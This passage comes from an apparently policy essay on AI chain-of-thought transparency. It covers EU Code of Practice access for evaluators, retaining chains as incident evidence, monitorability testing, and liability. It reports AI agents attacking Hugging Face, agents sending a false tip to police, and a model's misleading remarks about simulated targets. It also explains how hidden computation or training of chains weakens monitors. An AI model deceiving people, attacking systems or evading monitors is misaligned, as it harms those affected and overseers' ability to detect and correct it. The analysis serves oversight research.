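But changing one detail at a time can miss combinations, such as a postcode that counts against only young applicants. The bank also has to run the tests on the same version of the model with the same instructions, so it can't give a reliable explanation without good records. None of these tests would explain what the loan officer did. If the officer approves almost every recommendation without reading the file, Ana should learn that too, since Article 86 covers the system's role in the decision.

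The chain could still help her if it mentioned the postcode as a reason for refusal, because she would then have a good reason to demand a test of the postcode's effect. But sending her the chain alone would probably not satisfy either right, and the bank could give her a good explanation without it.

### What evaluators can ask for under the EU code

An evaluator may want to read thousands of chains to learn what a model tends to do, whereas an applicant needs an explanation of one decision. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses the evaluator's need in its safety chapter, which covers the models that pose the greatest risks. Companies can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose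 AI Code of Practice*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

Signatories to the code promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model on the market. This includes its chains of thought "if available" and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip this for a model that is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. For evaluations before release, the code's appendices list chains of thought as one example of what adequate access can include, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

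The words "if available" are ambiguous. They may exempt only models that don't write a chain, but a company could read them as also exempting any chain it has chosen not to release, which would make the promise nearly useless. The first reading is more convincing because the same measure includes a suggestion that companies monitor "hidden chains-of-thought", so the drafters knew that companies hold chains others can't see. The code also includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks.

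Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The code lists harder-to-read chains in a new model as an example of information to include. UK AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chains were more compressed would be relevant. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The code doesn't require these samples to include chains. Even if it did, five samples would rarely reveal an uncommon problem. If 2% of chains contained a plan to cheat, the chance of finding one among five would be about 10%.

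Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can request access to the models. Its inspectors would need more than an ordinary customer's account to read the full reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because these companies show customers only summaries.

Companies worry that outside access will expose their trade secrets. *Secure third-party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, maps the security risks of different kinds of access. These risks justify controls, such as letting evaluators read chains only on the company's premises, but not refusing everyone access. The Court similarly ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. That ruling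 concerns access to information about automated decisions, so it doesn't bind evaluators and AI companies, but the same arrangement could work for them.

Under the code's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, a signatory also normally can't delay or block evaluators from publishing for more than 30 business days. These rules don't settle how much of a chain of thought an evaluator may quote. OpenAI restricted such quotes in METR's public report.

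### Keeping chains as evidence

Access to the chains is of no use if the company has deleted them. Under the code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The signatory's final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and must describe the outputs that led to it and what contributed to those outputs. The signatory must keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years.

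This doesn't require companies to keep every chain. If a company deletes its agents' chains after 30 days and discovers an attack 60 days after it happened, it has no chains from the attack left to document. The code calls for procedures to preserve relevant information beforehand, because information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident. But it lets companies decide whether that includes chains.

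American state laws leave a wider gap. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents. The largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish their safety frameworks. But LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, finds that the laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could therefore report an attack without having kept the chains that might explain it. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which might give outsiders a chance to ask for chains, though an auditor could check a company's procedures without reading any.

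Keeping all chains for years would create a privacy problem, because a thief who broke into the archive could find details about users that never appear in the answers. Companies could reduce the risk by keeping customers' chains only briefly unless there is a sign of trouble. They could keep chains from their own test agents much longer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on OpenAI's internal tasks, so keeping their chains would have put far less customer data at risk.

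### Publishing monitorability results

Evaluators also need to know how much they can learn from a model's chains of thought. A 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues recommends that developers create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when training and releasing models. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version. But a developer might accept a small fall if training the reasoning directly made the model behave much better.

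A developer weighing the two has to consider both how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. Suppose an earlier version misbehaves in 100 of every million runs and the monitor catches 80% of these, so it misses 20. If a later version misbehaves in only 50 but the monitor catches 60%, the worse monitoring cancels out the better behaviour, and the monitor still misses 20.

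The monitor would flag 30 bad runs from the later version. A company that hadn't measured the fall in monitorability, and assumed that the monitor still caught 80% of bad runs, would infer that there were about 38 in all and that it had missed only 8. It would wrongly conclude that the later version was much safer. This risk is a good reason to run the tests even if no law requires them.

However, the proposal leaves the final decision to the developer. Korbak and colleagues ask companies to weigh monitorability but set no minimum. OpenAI published worse monitorability results for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor and still released the model, which is compatible with the proposal. Korbak and colleagues are cautious about firm rules because nobody yet knows what level of monitorability is enough, and because an absolute commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form could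 prevent companies from adopting better safety methods.

They also warn against a "false sense of safety", since a model can misbehave without writing anything suspicious. Publishing a score could make this worse if readers take it as a safety rating. A company could reduce the risk by reporting which monitor it used and which kinds of misbehaviour the monitor missed.

### Whether the public should see the chains

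In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, proposed similar recommendations as industry norms in its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommends publishing monitorability results and treating monitorability as a key safety feature. It also recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training chains to "look nice" and prefer designs that need a written chain for long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internals as from its chain.

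The words "all else equal" make these norms hard to break. A company can add a little hidden computation, decide that the gain in capability outweighs the loss, and still claim to follow the norms. The Forum sets no limit on the amount of hidden computation, so the norms could not have settled the dispute over Astra's recurrent depth.

The Forum declines to recommend public disclosure of chains, because public reactions could push companies to clean up the chains. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger but add that users could spot and report problems, and they make no recommendation. The blog post *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) takes the opposite position from the Forum. It argues that companies are making a fundamental decision about whether the people who depend on a model and the auditors who examine it can interpret it.

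The danger of training pressure is real, but the Forum's members also have a commercial interest in secrecy, and the argument applies mainly to public access. An evaluator who reads chains in confidence won't post an embarrassing passage online. But if a regulator reading in confidence could delay a release because of a worrying sentence in a chain, the company would still have a motive to train such sentences away.

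A regulator could counter this by checking how the company trains its chains as well as what they contain. It could require companies to disclose when a grader has read the chains, as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each done voluntarily after it happened by accident. When a chain contains a bad idea, the regulator could focus on whether the company investigated and what the model did next, rather than penalising the company merely because the idea appeared. Signatories to the EU code already have to describe the limitations of their safety measures, such as when training on examples of bad behaviour makes future cases harder to detect.

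### Accountability after an attack

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that companies must not make models more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. They begin with the 2026 Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. Winter directs LawAI, a legal research institute, which says he advised the European AI Office on the code.

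The agent that sent the police the false tip might have believed it, mistaken the police department for part of a simulation, or known that it was deceiving real officers. The message could be identical in all three cases, but the company would need to fix a different fault in each. Without a readable chain of thought, investigators would have much less evidence of which case it was.

One objection is that a company's responsibility need not depend on its model's reasoning. A law could make developers pay for any damage their agents cause, and the police department could then claim its costs without reading a chain of thought. This would be a good way to compensate victims, and it would still work if future models wrote no chain of thought. But the company could pay without finding the fault, so it might not know how to prevent another attack.

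Chains of thought would matter more if liability depended on whether the company had been careless. If its monitors had flagged dozens of chains about deceiving outsiders and nobody had acted, those chains would be evidence against the company. That risk would give it reasons to delete chains quickly or to train its models to write blander ones. A duty to keep records would address the deletion, but preventing the training would require a separate rule.

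A court could also take a chain of thought too literally. Claude Mythos 5's remarks that its targets were simulated looked like an honest mistake until Järviniemi and colleagues ran the model again. METR couldn't rerun most of the Hugging Face attackers because OpenAI had withdrawn the model. A law meant to establish why an agent caused harm would therefore have to require the company to preserve the model as well as its chains of thought.
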